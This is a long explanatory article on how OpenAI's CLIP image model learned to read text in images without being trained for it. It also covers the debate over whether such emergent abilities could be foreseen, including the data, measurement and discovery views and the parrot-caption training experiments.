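# How image models learned to read without being taught, and what that says about foreseeing AI abilities

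## How CLIP's developers found that it could read

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is an image model that OpenAI released in January 2021. It was trained on a single task, matching pictures from the internet with their captions. During the project, its developers noticed that the model had begun to read, although nobody had given it a reading task or examples of letters. When shown a photograph of a shop, it responded to the letters on the sign as well as to the shop.

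When CLIP appeared, machine reading was already an old field with its own data sets and specialised systems, and image models that needed to read had mostly relied on those systems. CLIP's reading was crude, and later models have long since surpassed it. The case is still interesting because it is a small example of a model acquiring a skill that its developers did not design, and it is documented well enough to study how CLIP learned to read, how people noticed, and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

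### Reading before 2021

Most image models contain a vision encoder, which turns an image's pixel values into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, that other parts of the system can use. Training adjusts the encoder until its embeddings are good for some purpose. In the 2010s, this was usually sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of a standard ImageNet model. ImageNet is a collection of 14 million images that more than 25,000 workers labelled by hand, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model. An encoder trained on those categories learns to give similar embeddings to two photographs of terriers. This training does little to separate the embeddings of two street signs with different words on them, because "street sign" is the right answer for both. Researchers found units in such encoders that responded to the presence of writing but were too coarse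 to distinguish one word from another.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text shown in an image into machine-readable characters. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to the optophone of 1914, which converted printed patterns into tones for a listener, and to a machine of 1929 that compared shapes against templates. By the late 2010s neural networks had replaced the templates, but the systems were still built specifically to read text, and people had to train them on text that somebody had already transcribed.

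*Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes a good example of a system built to read text in images. Facebook ran it on the images that users uploaded, and designed it to handle hundreds of millions a day. It used two separately trained networks. The first, a detector, drew a rectangle around each word in the image. The second, a recogniser, estimated the most likely character at each position along the rectangle. For the word LEARNING, it might output L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G, where a hyphen stands for a blank. The software then deleted the repeats and the blanks.

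All of this needed labelled text. The engineers used COCO-Text, a public collection of more than 63,000 images with 145,000 labelled pieces of text. They also made about 400,000 synthetic images by laying random words over photographs, and had human raters annotate thousands of real images. Adding COCO-Text and the hand-annotated images raised the detector's average precision by 57% compared with using synthetic images alone.

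An image model that needed the words on a sign would get them from a system like Rosetta. In *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) studied visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a photograph. They collected 45,336 questions that required reading text in the photograph, such as number plates and brand names. A leading model at the time answered 13% of them correctly, compared with 85% for people. Its accuracy rose to 18% when the researchers gave it the words Rosetta had extracted from each photograph. A redesigned model, which could also copy one of those words directly into its answer, reached just under 27%.

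Singh and colleagues had considered training one network end to end and waiting for it to learn to read. To answer a question about text in an image, the network would have to find the text, turn pixels into symbols, relate the symbols to the rest of the scene and decide whether to copy them out. They thought it "hopelessly implausible" that all those skills would emerge from a score for right answers alone, so they advised building in optical character recognition (OCR).

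### The matching task

OpenAI's team wanted a vision encoder that would be useful for many tasks without fresh labelling for each. They did not build in OCR and had no particular reason to think about it. They proposed to train the encoder on text that already accompanied images online, and gathered 400 million pairs of images and captions. For variety, they drew up a list of 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least a hundred times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. They matched the terms against the captions. No one chose images for the writing in them or marked where the writing was.

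CLIP has a vision encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a typed caption into an embedding of the same length. The two are trained together by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

In each training step, the software draws N images at random, along with their captions, computes all the embeddings and scales each to length one. It then compares every image with every caption by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the products. The result is a similarity between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by a scaling factor that CLIP also learns. The scaled similarities fill a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption. The N correct pairings lie on the diagonal, and every other cell is a mismatch.

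The loss, the number that training tries to make small, rewards high values on the diagonal relative to everything else. For the image in row i, with scaled similarities s(i,1) to s(i,N), the model's probability for the correct caption is

p(i) = exp(s(i,i)) / [exp(s(i,1)) + … + exp(s(i,N))]

and the loss for that row is −log p(i). The same calculation runs down each column, where the problem is to find the right image for a given caption, and the software averages all the results. It then works out how a small change to each weight in the two encoders would affect that average, nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it, and draws the next batch. OpenAI set N at 32,768. The table therefore had more than a billion cells, and a blind guess at the right caption would succeed once in 32,768 attempts.

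A batch of three is enough to see where reading comes in. Suppose two of the images show brick shopfronts, closed, with the shutters down. One has BAKERY painted over the door and the other has PHARMACY. The third image shows a dog on a beach. Suppose also that the vision encoder is already competent with objects but cannot read. It can tell that the shop captions belong with the shops, and that is as far as it gets. The scaled similarities (invented here, for easy arithmetic) might be these:

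| | "Bakery on Mill Road" | "Pharmacy on Mill Road" | "Our dog at the seaside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopfront, sign reads BAKERY | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shopfront, sign reads PHARMACY | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog on a beach | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The model gives the dog's correct caption a probability of about 0.99. It can only guess between the two shop captions, so each shop's correct caption gets a probability just under 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.70. The average loss is 0.47 over the three rows and the same over the columns.

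If the encoder changes so that the shape of the painted word affects the embedding, the scores for the two correct shop pairings rise to 7 and those for the two crossed pairings fall to 3. Each shop then has a probability of 0.98 for its own caption. The average loss drops from 0.47 to 0.017, so nearly all of the earlier loss in this batch came from the encoder's inability to read the signs.

Training favours any visible feature that separates one caption from another, and nothing in that arithmetic refers to letters. If the pharmacy had a green cross outside, the cross would have worked just as well. With the shutters down, only the lettering distinguishes the two shops. The model can learn from the lettering even when the caption doesn't contain the word on the sign, since "Fresh rolls from seven" also fits BAKERY better than PHARMACY. But the connection is clearest in what researchers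 later called parrot captions, which repeat a word printed in their image.

Batch size probably matters too. Three random pictures from the web will seldom include two closed shops, but a batch of 32,768 will include many shopfronts, book covers and cereal packets that differ mainly in the words on them. An encoder that recognises only objects will keep making mistakes on those.

OpenAI chose this task because it required less computing. The team had first trained a model to generate an image's caption, but had difficulty scaling it up. In small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive version was 4 to 10 times as efficient, measured by how well the model classified ImageNet photographs. Even so, the best CLIP model took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors.

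### The observation

Early in CLIP's development, its developers noticed that it was starting to learn what they called primitive OCR, and this ability appeared to improve steadily as the project went on. They described noticing it qualitatively, in the model's behaviour, and only afterwards chose tests to measure it.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, "first observed that CLIP was learning to read," according to the list of contributions at the end of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). This companion study, published that March in the online journal Distill, examined what individual units inside CLIP respond to. The list also credits Radford with proposing research on typographic attacks after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images. In these attacks, a written word placed on an object makes the model misidentify it.

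A note like this from people who were there is good evidence of who first noticed that CLIP could read, but it doesn't establish when, or exactly what Radford saw. The remark about steady improvement is also hard to interpret, because developers change the model's size and the length of training, among other things, during a project like this one. An impression that reading got better "over the project" therefore doesn't show how reading improved in a single model as it trained.

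### The tests of 2021

CLIP cannot write out the text it sees, because its only output is a measure of how similar an image is to a piece of text. Any test of its reading has to work around this. Li and colleagues define OCR as faithful transcription, meaning a complete record of the visible text in which every element can be checked against the image. CLIP does not perform OCR by that standard. OpenAI's researchers used the term more loosely, to mean the ability to tell from pixels which characters or words are present, and they tested CLIP for it in two ways.

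In a zero-shot test, a model attempts a task it wasn't specifically trained to do. For CLIP, the test is always multiple choice. The tester writes a caption for each possible answer, and the caption with the highest similarity to the image is taken as CLIP's answer. To sort pictures of cats and dogs, the tester writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". For handwritten digits, the tester writes ten captions, one for each digit.

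The other method is the linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and fits a simple classifier to the embeddings. This classifier can only weight the numbers in an embedding, add them up and compare totals, so it cannot learn to read by itself. If it labels the images correctly, the embeddings must already have contained the information in an accessible form.

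The team chose five data sets. MNIST consists of single handwritten digits, Street View House Numbers (SVHN) of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and IIIT5K of single words cropped from natural images. The other two require a system to make some use of the text's meaning. Hateful Memes is a collection of captioned pictures, and a system has to pick out the hateful ones. SST-2 is a standard set of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The researchers turned each sentence into an image of black text on a white background and gave CLIP the image.

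| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4% | 99.2% | 92.5%, logistic regression on raw pixels |
| SVHN, whole numbers | 51.0% | – | 96.4%, best published system |
| IIIT5K, choosing from 1,000 words | 90.0% | – | 98.9%, best published system |
| Hateful Memes (ranking score, 50 = chance) | 63.3 | 77.3 | 78.0, best single model |
| SST-2 as images | 67.9% | 80.5% | 80.0%, averaged word vectors |

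Logistic regression on raw pixels beat zero-shot CLIP by four points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression is about the simplest method in machine learning. It gives each pixel a weight for each digit and adds up the results. The comparison slightly favoured it, since it had tens of thousands of labelled digits to learn from and CLIP had none, but the developers still listed the result among the model's limitations. They searched the training data for pictures resembling MNIST digits and found almost none, which suggests that CLIP could not read much beyond the kinds of writing it had seen in training. The probe scored 99.2% on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the ten captions were a poor way of getting at it. People who test models for unexpected abilities can miss information that a model has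 in the same way.

CLIP did worse on house numbers. Its 51% accuracy on whole numbers was well below any published result, and the researchers found from its errors that it had trouble with repeated characters and with small, blurry images. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues point out that vision encoders of that generation worked on images of 224 to 384 pixels a side, at which small characters can disappear.

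CLIP did much better with words. It scored 90% on IIIT5K, about the same as the 89.6% scored by a word reader that Max Jaderberg and colleagues had published in 2014. Their system was built for the task, although it was old by 2021. Both systems only had to pick the right word from a list of a thousand, which is much easier than spelling it out.

The sentence test best supports the claim that CLIP had acquired something new. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings judged 80.5% of the rendered film-review sentences correctly, where guessing would get about half. The comparison system received the sentences as typed text, replaced each word with a ready-made list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the lists, ignoring word order. This method is weak (the best systems of the time scored 97.5%), and a model could reach the same level by recognizing a few telling words such as "dull"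 or "superb", though CLIP had to recognize them from pixels.

Other vision encoders mostly could not read. The team ran linear probes on 56 models besides CLIP, and the best scores were 59.0% on the rendered sentences and 58.6 on Hateful Memes. Zero-shot CLIP beat both without labelled examples of either task. On MNIST, the best rival probe scored 98.9%, almost the same as CLIP's. Handwritten digits can evidently be separated by shape alone, so a high MNIST score is poor evidence that an encoder can read. The sentence and meme results are stronger evidence. On memes, CLIP's probe also came within 0.7 points of the best single model, which was given the text of each meme in typed form.

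OpenAI summarised these results in a footnote to its announcement, calling zero-shot OCR performance "mixed" and the underlying representation "quite useful", which seems about right for 2021. These figures don't show how well current models read. On OmniDocBench, a test of transcribing whole document pages, Li and colleagues report scores of 84 to 94 out of 100 for general-purpose models that take in images and text, and up to 97 for systems specialised in documents.

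### What nobody planned

CLIP's developers did not teach it to read the way Facebook's engineers taught Rosetta. They supplied no transcriptions as labels and drew no boxes around words. The loss had no term for recognising characters correctly, and the system contained no OCR engine.

Text was nevertheless half of every training example, because each of CLIP's 400 million images came with a caption. Someone who posts a photograph of a sign with the caption "Bakery on Mill Road" has labelled the sign without meaning to. This is a poorer label than those in COCO-Text, because it doesn't mark where the word is and mixes it with others that appear nowhere in the picture. Very often, captions leave out the writing in the image altogether. But CLIP's training set had more than six thousand times as many images as COCO-Text, and CLIP was trained to use any connection between lettering and caption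 that helped match them.

The developers had also planned for CLIP to learn broadly. OpenAI explained the team's intuition that, to solve the matching task, CLIP would have to learn to recognise a wide variety of visual concepts and associate them with their names. Written words fit that description fairly well. The company called learning OCR an "exciting behavior that does not occur in standard ImageNet models", which is evidence that the team was pleased, but weaker evidence that it was surprised.

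CLIP undermined the working assumption behind Singh and colleagues' design, that a general image model would read only if engineers built a text-reading component into it. It does not quite prove them wrong, because they doubted that a network could learn to read only from right and wrong answers to questions, and their own training set had some 35,000 questions. CLIP learned from captions, which are a different signal, and it had over ten thousand times as many examples.

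## Three views of what the case shows

Researchers broadly agree on what happened with CLIP, but they draw different lessons from cases like it. Some think nobody can know a large model's particular abilities in advance, so people have to look for them (the discovery view). Others reply that CLIP learned to read from its training data, and that anyone who had looked through the captions would have expected it (the data view). A third group attributes the surprise to testing, because a crude test can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump (the measurement view).

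Most of the argument has been about language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. It also applies fairly well to CLIP.

### Three senses of "unforeseen"

An ability can be unforeseen because nobody predicted it, because nobody intended it, or because nobody noticed it once it was there. These senses are easy to confuse. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the paper that set the terms of the debate, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call abilities unpredictable in all three senses within a few lines. They mean that nobody could have extrapolated the abilities from smaller models, that training did not explicitly include the tasks, and that people probably don't know everything the models can do.

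Nobody made reading a goal for CLIP, but Alec Radford noticed the ability during development and OpenAI published five tests of it. CLIP is therefore a poor example of a hidden ability.

Prediction is harder to judge. OpenAI expected CLIP to learn a wide variety of visual concepts, but that is too vague to count as a forecast that it would learn to read. The three views differ mainly over the claim that nobody could have predicted this, which is much stronger than the claim that nobody did.

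### The discovery view

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, begin with the loss, which developers can predict very well. As a developer increases a model's size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a regular curve. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a developer can fit it to small models and predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, think this is a large part of why companies are willing to spend so much on training.

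But the loss is an average over all the training data, and any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Their best-known example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

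The weather comparison explains how one ability can jump while the loss falls smoothly. It doesn't show that jumps are common, and Ganguli and colleagues admit it is unclear when or why jumps happen.

Their other argument doesn't depend on abilities appearing in sudden jumps. People can give a large model almost any input, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to try an input that calls for it. A developer can train, test and release a model without knowing most of what it can do.

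CLIP's developers made a similar point a year earlier. Anyone can create a new classification task for CLIP by typing a few captions, without further training, so no list of things to test can be complete. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the main CLIP paper, compares the model with GPT-3 in this respect and describes a vast range of capabilities, many "made clear only after testing for them".

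Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, repeated that remark and gave an example of how much results depend on the choice of test. They had CLIP sort photographs of faces into categories that included some crime-related and some non-human labels. CLIP assigned those labels most often to people under 20, but did so far less often when the researchers added the label "child" to the list. The model and the photographs were the same both times, so a tester who tried only one list would have got a misleading picture of CLIP's behaviour.

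Wei and colleagues add a case in which GPT-3's developers guessed wrong about what an ability required. Given a single example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later did better than chance with PaLM, a larger model without the architectural changes they had suggested. If GPT-3's own developers could make this mistake, a list of expected abilities is unlikely to be complete.

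This view is still current. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), treats sudden jumps as a reason to doubt that anyone can foresee abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes capabilities that appear suddenly past some threshold of size or computing power, but it immediately adds the objection that the suddenness may come from the scoring.

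Wei and colleagues reason that if an ability is absent in smaller models, it can't be predicted by extrapolating from them. This reasoning about jumps has a gap, because it rules out only one way of forecasting, extending the trend in past scores on the same task. Somebody might still have predicted the ability from the training data or from a finer-grained score.

### The data view

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) is about CLIP's reading in particular. Lin and colleagues argue that when a caption repeats a word shown in the image, the model can match the two by spotting that word, without recognising anything else in the scene. They found these "parrot captions" to be very common in a public collection of two billion images from the web, and concluded that such captions are the source of CLIP's ability to spot text, "instead of emergence".

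Lin and colleagues also regard the ability, which OpenAI had called exciting, as a fault. They call it a bias, a shortcut that draws the model's attention away from what the picture shows. This disagreement doesn't affect the argument about foresight, because the training rewarded reading whether or not it was welcome.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a more general argument that supports this view in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Their contrasting example is quartz. When enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, the crystal becomes piezoelectric, meaning that squeezing it produces a voltage. This property comes from many simple parts following simple rules, without design, learning or selection. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence.

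Brains, economies and language models take in large amounts of structure from a complicated environment. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in", and note that people usually describe the results as "learned", "trained" or "evolved". They think familiar ideas such as learning and compression adequately describe most of what AI researchers have called emergent. By this reasoning, a model that can read after training on 400 million captioned images has learned something its training material contained.

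The data view is attractive partly because it also explains some of CLIP's failures. For example, CLIP's weakness on handwritten digits fits the near absence of such pictures from its training data. The main CLIP paper also supports this view. In its conclusion, the developers write that CLIP models learn many tasks during training to optimise their objective.

By 2025 some researchers assumed that image models would learn to read. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP models on a large web data set that probably included many images with their captions printed in them. They therefore expected the models to learn eventually, and set out to find when.

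The weakness of the data view is that it relies on hindsight. Lin and colleagues traced the ability to the captions when everyone already knew that CLIP could read. It is less clear what someone would have concluded from the same captions in 2019, when Singh and colleagues thought it hopeless to wait for reading to emerge from a score for right answers. Captions contain traces of many skills, and CLIP did not learn all of them. In OpenAI's tests on surveillance footage, for instance, it did little better than chance at detecting small details such as a person standing in the corner. A defender of the data view could answer that captions seldom mention a figure in the corner of a car park. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once the result is known. To support a claim about foresight, someone would have to predict from the data which abilities will follow, before the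 results are known.

### The measurement view

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, question whether there was a jump to explain. They note that reports of emergent abilities describe sharp and unpredictable changes, and argue that the way researchers score a test can produce both features.

Suppose a test gives a point only for a completely correct five-digit answer. As a model improves from one correct digit to four, its score may stay at zero, then rise sharply as the model starts to get the fifth. Small tests make this worse, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will most likely score zero on a hundred questions and look as if it can't do the task at all.

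Their suspicion came from published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in it appeared under two scores. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few jumps may appear by chance, because over 200 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 families of models make tens of thousands of combinations to look through.

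Schaeffer put the conclusion bluntly to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." In the paper, the three researchers are more careful. They say the emergent abilities reported so far may well be a mirage, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) also attributes the apparent sharpness largely to scores such as accuracy, but still looks for a mathematical account of emergence.

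Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about how the same answers are marked. Another problem is elicitation, because a tester can get worse answers than the model is capable of giving. Wei and colleagues give some reasons to take this problem seriously, even though they are the main source for the idea of emergent abilities. Most of the tests they survey use few-shot prompting, in which the tester shows the model a few solved examples before the real question. They note that models have solved problems they fail with ordinary examples when the examples included the intermediate steps. They suggest that better prompting might bring out in smaller models some abilities so far seen only in large ones.

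Krakauer and colleagues report a stronger version of this view from other researchers. These researchers argue that the apparently new abilities arise because larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and because extra training teaches them to follow instructions. If so, part of what looks like a new skill is the model getting better at responding to the test.

CLIP's results on handwritten digits are a small example of the same problem, because the linear probe revealed information in the embeddings that comparing the images with ten typed captions had not.

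Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about scoring. They accepted that exact-match scores can hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where there is no partly correct answer to reward. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that picking one option from a list is also scored as all-or-nothing, and that the jumps they examined disappeared when the score used the probability the model gives each option. In 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the mirage argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

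Another objection is practical: people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A system that misreads one of the seven characters on a number plate has identified the wrong car. Its users may still see the ability arrive suddenly, even if the number of correct characters has risen smoothly. Developers can get earlier warning from a finer score, but only if they know which score to watch.

### What counts as emergent

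Part of this disagreement is about the word "emergent". Berti and colleagues recount that George Henry Lewes coined it in 1877 and that the physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody can work out by extrapolating from a few.

Wei and colleagues applied this idea to language models, defining an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Schaeffer and colleagues challenge a narrower idea, that a model's outputs on a particular task change sharply and unpredictably as the model grows. Other researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model can do without being explicitly trained to do it.

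*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises the definition by size for ignoring what happens inside a model and for suggesting that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. It includes a thought experiment in which people only ever use models big enough to have all the abilities in question. They would not know how small models perform, so they could not say which abilities met the definition, even though the large models would be no different.

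Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if the network has organised itself internally so that a much simpler description predicts what the network does. In the same way, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. The network's reorganisation doesn't have to be abrupt. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard, under which researchers would look for a compact mechanism inside the model and check that interfering with it changes the behaviour. They add that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

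Whether CLIP's reading was emergent depends on which of these definitions one uses. It was clearly emergent in the loose sense, since nobody gave CLIP a reading task. Applying Wei's definition would require comparing CLIP models of different sizes, though the developers' impression of steady improvement is weak evidence against a sharp change. Applying Krakauer's standard would require examining the mechanism. Lin and colleagues' phrase "instead of emergence" sets up a conflict that needn't exist, since an ability can come from the captions and still be missing in small models.

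### Where the views are compatible

Park and colleagues' study combines two of the views. They expected reading because of the data, but this didn't tell them when it would appear, and they report that it appeared abruptly, only after substantial training. The result also bears on the measurement view, because Schaeffer and colleagues had written in 2023 that they knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models. But Park and colleagues used an all-or-nothing score, counting only whether the correct text ranked first, so their finding doesn't rule out that the ability grew gradually.

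Wei and colleagues agree that data matters. They expect better data to lower the model size at which some abilities appear, and they think models may never learn tasks far from anything in their training data. Berti and colleagues conclude that finer scores smooth out some of the jumps but not others.

A better scoring method helps only with tasks that somebody has already thought of. Schaeffer and colleagues could show smooth progress in addition because everyone knew to test it. Ganguli and colleagues' point about untried inputs holds even if every learning curve is smooth, since somebody still has to think of testing the task. The measurement view is therefore strongest against claims that nobody could have predicted an ability, and less helpful with abilities that nobody has noticed.

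The views conflict most over how much a developer could know in advance. Their supporters did not write out predictions for CLIP, but if one takes each view in a strong form, the arguments imply roughly this:

| | Discovery view | Data view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A poor guide to which abilities will appear | Many captions repeat words in their images, and a model trained without such captions reads badly | No particular prediction |
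| Learning curve | Close to chance for a long time, then a jump | Reading improves as the model sees more captions that reward it; the curve could have either shape | Smooth under a score that gives partial credit |
| Gap between tested and actual ability | Large, because nobody can try every input | Small where the data shows testers what to look for | Large with crude scores or poor prompts, and smaller with better ones |
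| Chance of a forecast | Good for the overall loss, poor for a particular ability | Good for whether reading will appear, less so for when | Good for a known task, given a fine enough score and enough test questions |

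## Did the training data teach reading?

If CLIP learned to read from its captions, web captions should often repeat words printed in their images, and a model trained without such captions should read badly. Lin and colleagues tested both predictions on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion images and captions from the web. Their results mostly support this explanation, at least for models that learn from captions. Later researchers found that encoders can learn to read to some extent from images alone, so captions can't be the whole explanation.

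### Counting parrot captions

Lin and colleagues used a text-spotting model called DeepSolo to list the words in every image. They then scored each image and its caption by the share of the caption's distinct words that also appear in the image. One caption in the collection is "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", and the bag in the picture has the first five words printed on it. Five of the seven caption words are in the image, so the pair scores 0.71. They call any caption that scores above zero a parrot caption.

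DeepSolo found text in 54.6% of the images. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words were printed in the image. This count misses words that DeepSolo misspelled, so Lin and colleagues repeated it with a looser match that allows small spelling differences, and the share rose to 30.5%. The looser match may count some words that only look alike, so the true share is probably between the two.

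One of the paper's headline figures is wrong, or at least doesn't follow from its data. The introduction says that over 90% of captions share at least one word with the image, but by the paper's own count about 664 million do, which is 61% of the images that contain text and 33% of the whole collection. The paper later gives the figure as around 60%. Even so, in a third of LAION-2B, reading a word in the image helps to find the right caption. Many of these images are book covers, posters, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides.

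A caption that repeats a printed word doesn't prove that CLIP uses the word. Lin and colleagues tested this by painting out the text in each image, filling the gap from the surrounding pixels, and measuring how similar CLIP rated the image and its caption. For images containing text, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over any part of an image can lower the similarity, so they also tried painting out areas whose shapes were taken from the text in other images. This lowered the average only to 0.326.

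They then painted out only the words that the caption repeated. The similarity fell to 0.299, almost as far as when they removed all the text, while painting out corresponding random areas left it at 0.334. CLIP's match therefore depended mainly on the repeated words. But some images matched their captions better without the text, presumably because a watermark or a name on a bag had been a distraction.

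### Training with and without the text

Painting out the text in images shows that a trained model relies on it. To find out whether models learn to read from such text, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million or 12 million image-caption pairs. Some subsets were random samples, some contained only images with no text in them, and some contained only images with text.

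The models trained only on images with text responded most strongly to written words, and those trained only on images without text responded least. The order was reversed for recognising objects. With 12 million pairs and one common type of encoder, the models correctly classified 40.9% of ImageNet photographs after training on images without text, 36.0% after training on a random sample and 12.9% after training only on images with text.

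Their measure of reading was fairly crude. They drew single words on plain backgrounds and averaged the similarity between each picture and the typed word. The average measures how strongly a model matches the right word, but not whether it would have matched a wrong word just as strongly. Similarities can also be higher in one model than another for reasons unrelated to reading.

A second set of experiments gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model that learns from images and captions, on different selections of 3 million pairs, then tuned each version to answer questions about images. Their tests included TextVQA, the reading questions that Singh and colleagues collected in 2019, and VQAv2, which asks ordinary questions about photographs.

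| Pairs used to train BLIP | Reading questions (TextVQA) | Ordinary questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| No text in the images | 13.7% | 71.2% |
| Text in every image, but no caption repeats it | 14.0% | 71.1% |
| Random sample | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| Text in every image | 19.1% | 68.9% |
| At least 30% of caption words printed in the image | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| All caption words printed in the image | 18.5% | 66.2% |

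The most informative result is BLIP's score of 14.0% after training on images that all contained text their captions never repeated. That was barely higher than its score after training on images without text. When the captions did repeat the words, its score rose by about five points. At this scale, then, BLIP learned to read mainly from captions that repeated the text in the images. This fits contrastive training, in which text in an image matters only if it helps to tell one caption from another.

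Repeating more of the caption in the image did not keep improving the reading score. BLIP read slightly worse when every caption word was printed in the image than when at least 30% were, and the CLIP models showed no steady gain either. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions whose words all appear in the image tend to be short. They got the best reading score, 21.1%, by choosing image-caption pairs whose CLIP match score fell by at least 0.2 when they painted out the text. Counting repeated words is therefore a good way to predict whether a model will learn to read at all, but not how well it will read.

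These differences are small. The BLIP models all had the same practice with reading questions during tuning, so that practice can't explain why some did better than others.

Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model to test whether CLIP could do without images that contain writing. They removed every LAION image in which DeepSolo found writing and trained on 107 million of the remaining pairs. The model's average similarity for drawn words was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It still classified 52.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without specific training, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's. Some of the difference could come from OpenAI's larger training set. However, a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from another web collection, DataComp, scored 0.268 on drawn words, even though it was much worse at recognising objects. Removing the text therefore seems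 to explain most of the gap on drawn words.

### CLIP helped choose the data

Using LAION to explain how CLIP learned to read is circular, because LAION's compilers filtered the data with OpenAI's CLIP. They discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. CLIP could already read, so a caption that repeated a word printed in the image was more likely to pass.

The average LAION image with text scored 0.056 above the cut-off, and it lost 0.038 of that margin when Lin and colleagues painted out the text. Many pairs were therefore probably included because CLIP could read the text in the image. A photograph of a bakery, for example, might have passed with the caption "Bakery on Mill Road" but failed with "Saturday morning".

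LAION therefore almost certainly contains a higher share of parrot captions than the web pages it came from. It also didn't exist when OpenAI trained CLIP. The figures of 54.6% and 15.4% describe a collection made using CLIP, and they may overstate how often repeated words appeared in CLIP's own training data. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs it used, so outside researchers can't check.

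Conceptual 12M (CC12M) is a fairer proxy. Its compilers selected pairs of web images and captions by rules, without using CLIP. Lin and colleagues applied the same procedure to 9.2 million of its images and found text in 37% of them. By exact match, 6.2% of caption words were printed in the image, less than half the share in LAION. With the looser match, the figure was 16.8%.

Rules have biases too, and nobody knows how closely CC12M resembles CLIP's data. If the same share of images contained text in both, about 150 million of CLIP's training images did. Even by this more cautious estimate, CLIP had a great deal of writing to learn from.

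Training on CC12M had similar effects on reading. With 3 million pairs and the same type of encoder, the average similarity for drawn words was 0.121 after training on images without text, 0.186 after training on a random sample, and 0.220 after training only on images with text. Training only on images with text harmed object recognition much less than it did with LAION. ImageNet accuracy was 16.1%, against 20.5% for the random sample, compared with 7.1% and 20.4% in the matching LAION experiment. The drop was probably so severe with LAION because its captions repeat the text in the images so heavily.

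The unfiltered DataComp models are also evidence against CLIP's filtering having produced the finding. One trained on 1.28 billion pairs, none of them selected by a CLIP model, scored 0.338 on drawn words, slightly above OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP, an open model trained on LAION-2B, scored 0.368. Its higher score is consistent with CLIP filtering strengthening reading in the next model, but OpenCLIP also had five times as many training pairs as OpenAI's CLIP.

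The circularity is a good reason to distrust LAION's exact percentages as a description of CLIP's training data. It doesn't undermine the training experiments, because Lin and colleagues chose and counted the data for the models they compared.

### Learning from images alone

If models could learn to read only from repeated captions, an encoder trained without captions should not learn to read. For some years the evidence seemed to support this. *Cambrian-1* (2024) connected 23 vision encoders to a language model and tested each combination on questions about images. The encoders trained with captions did much better on text and charts than the self-supervised ones, which learn from images alone.

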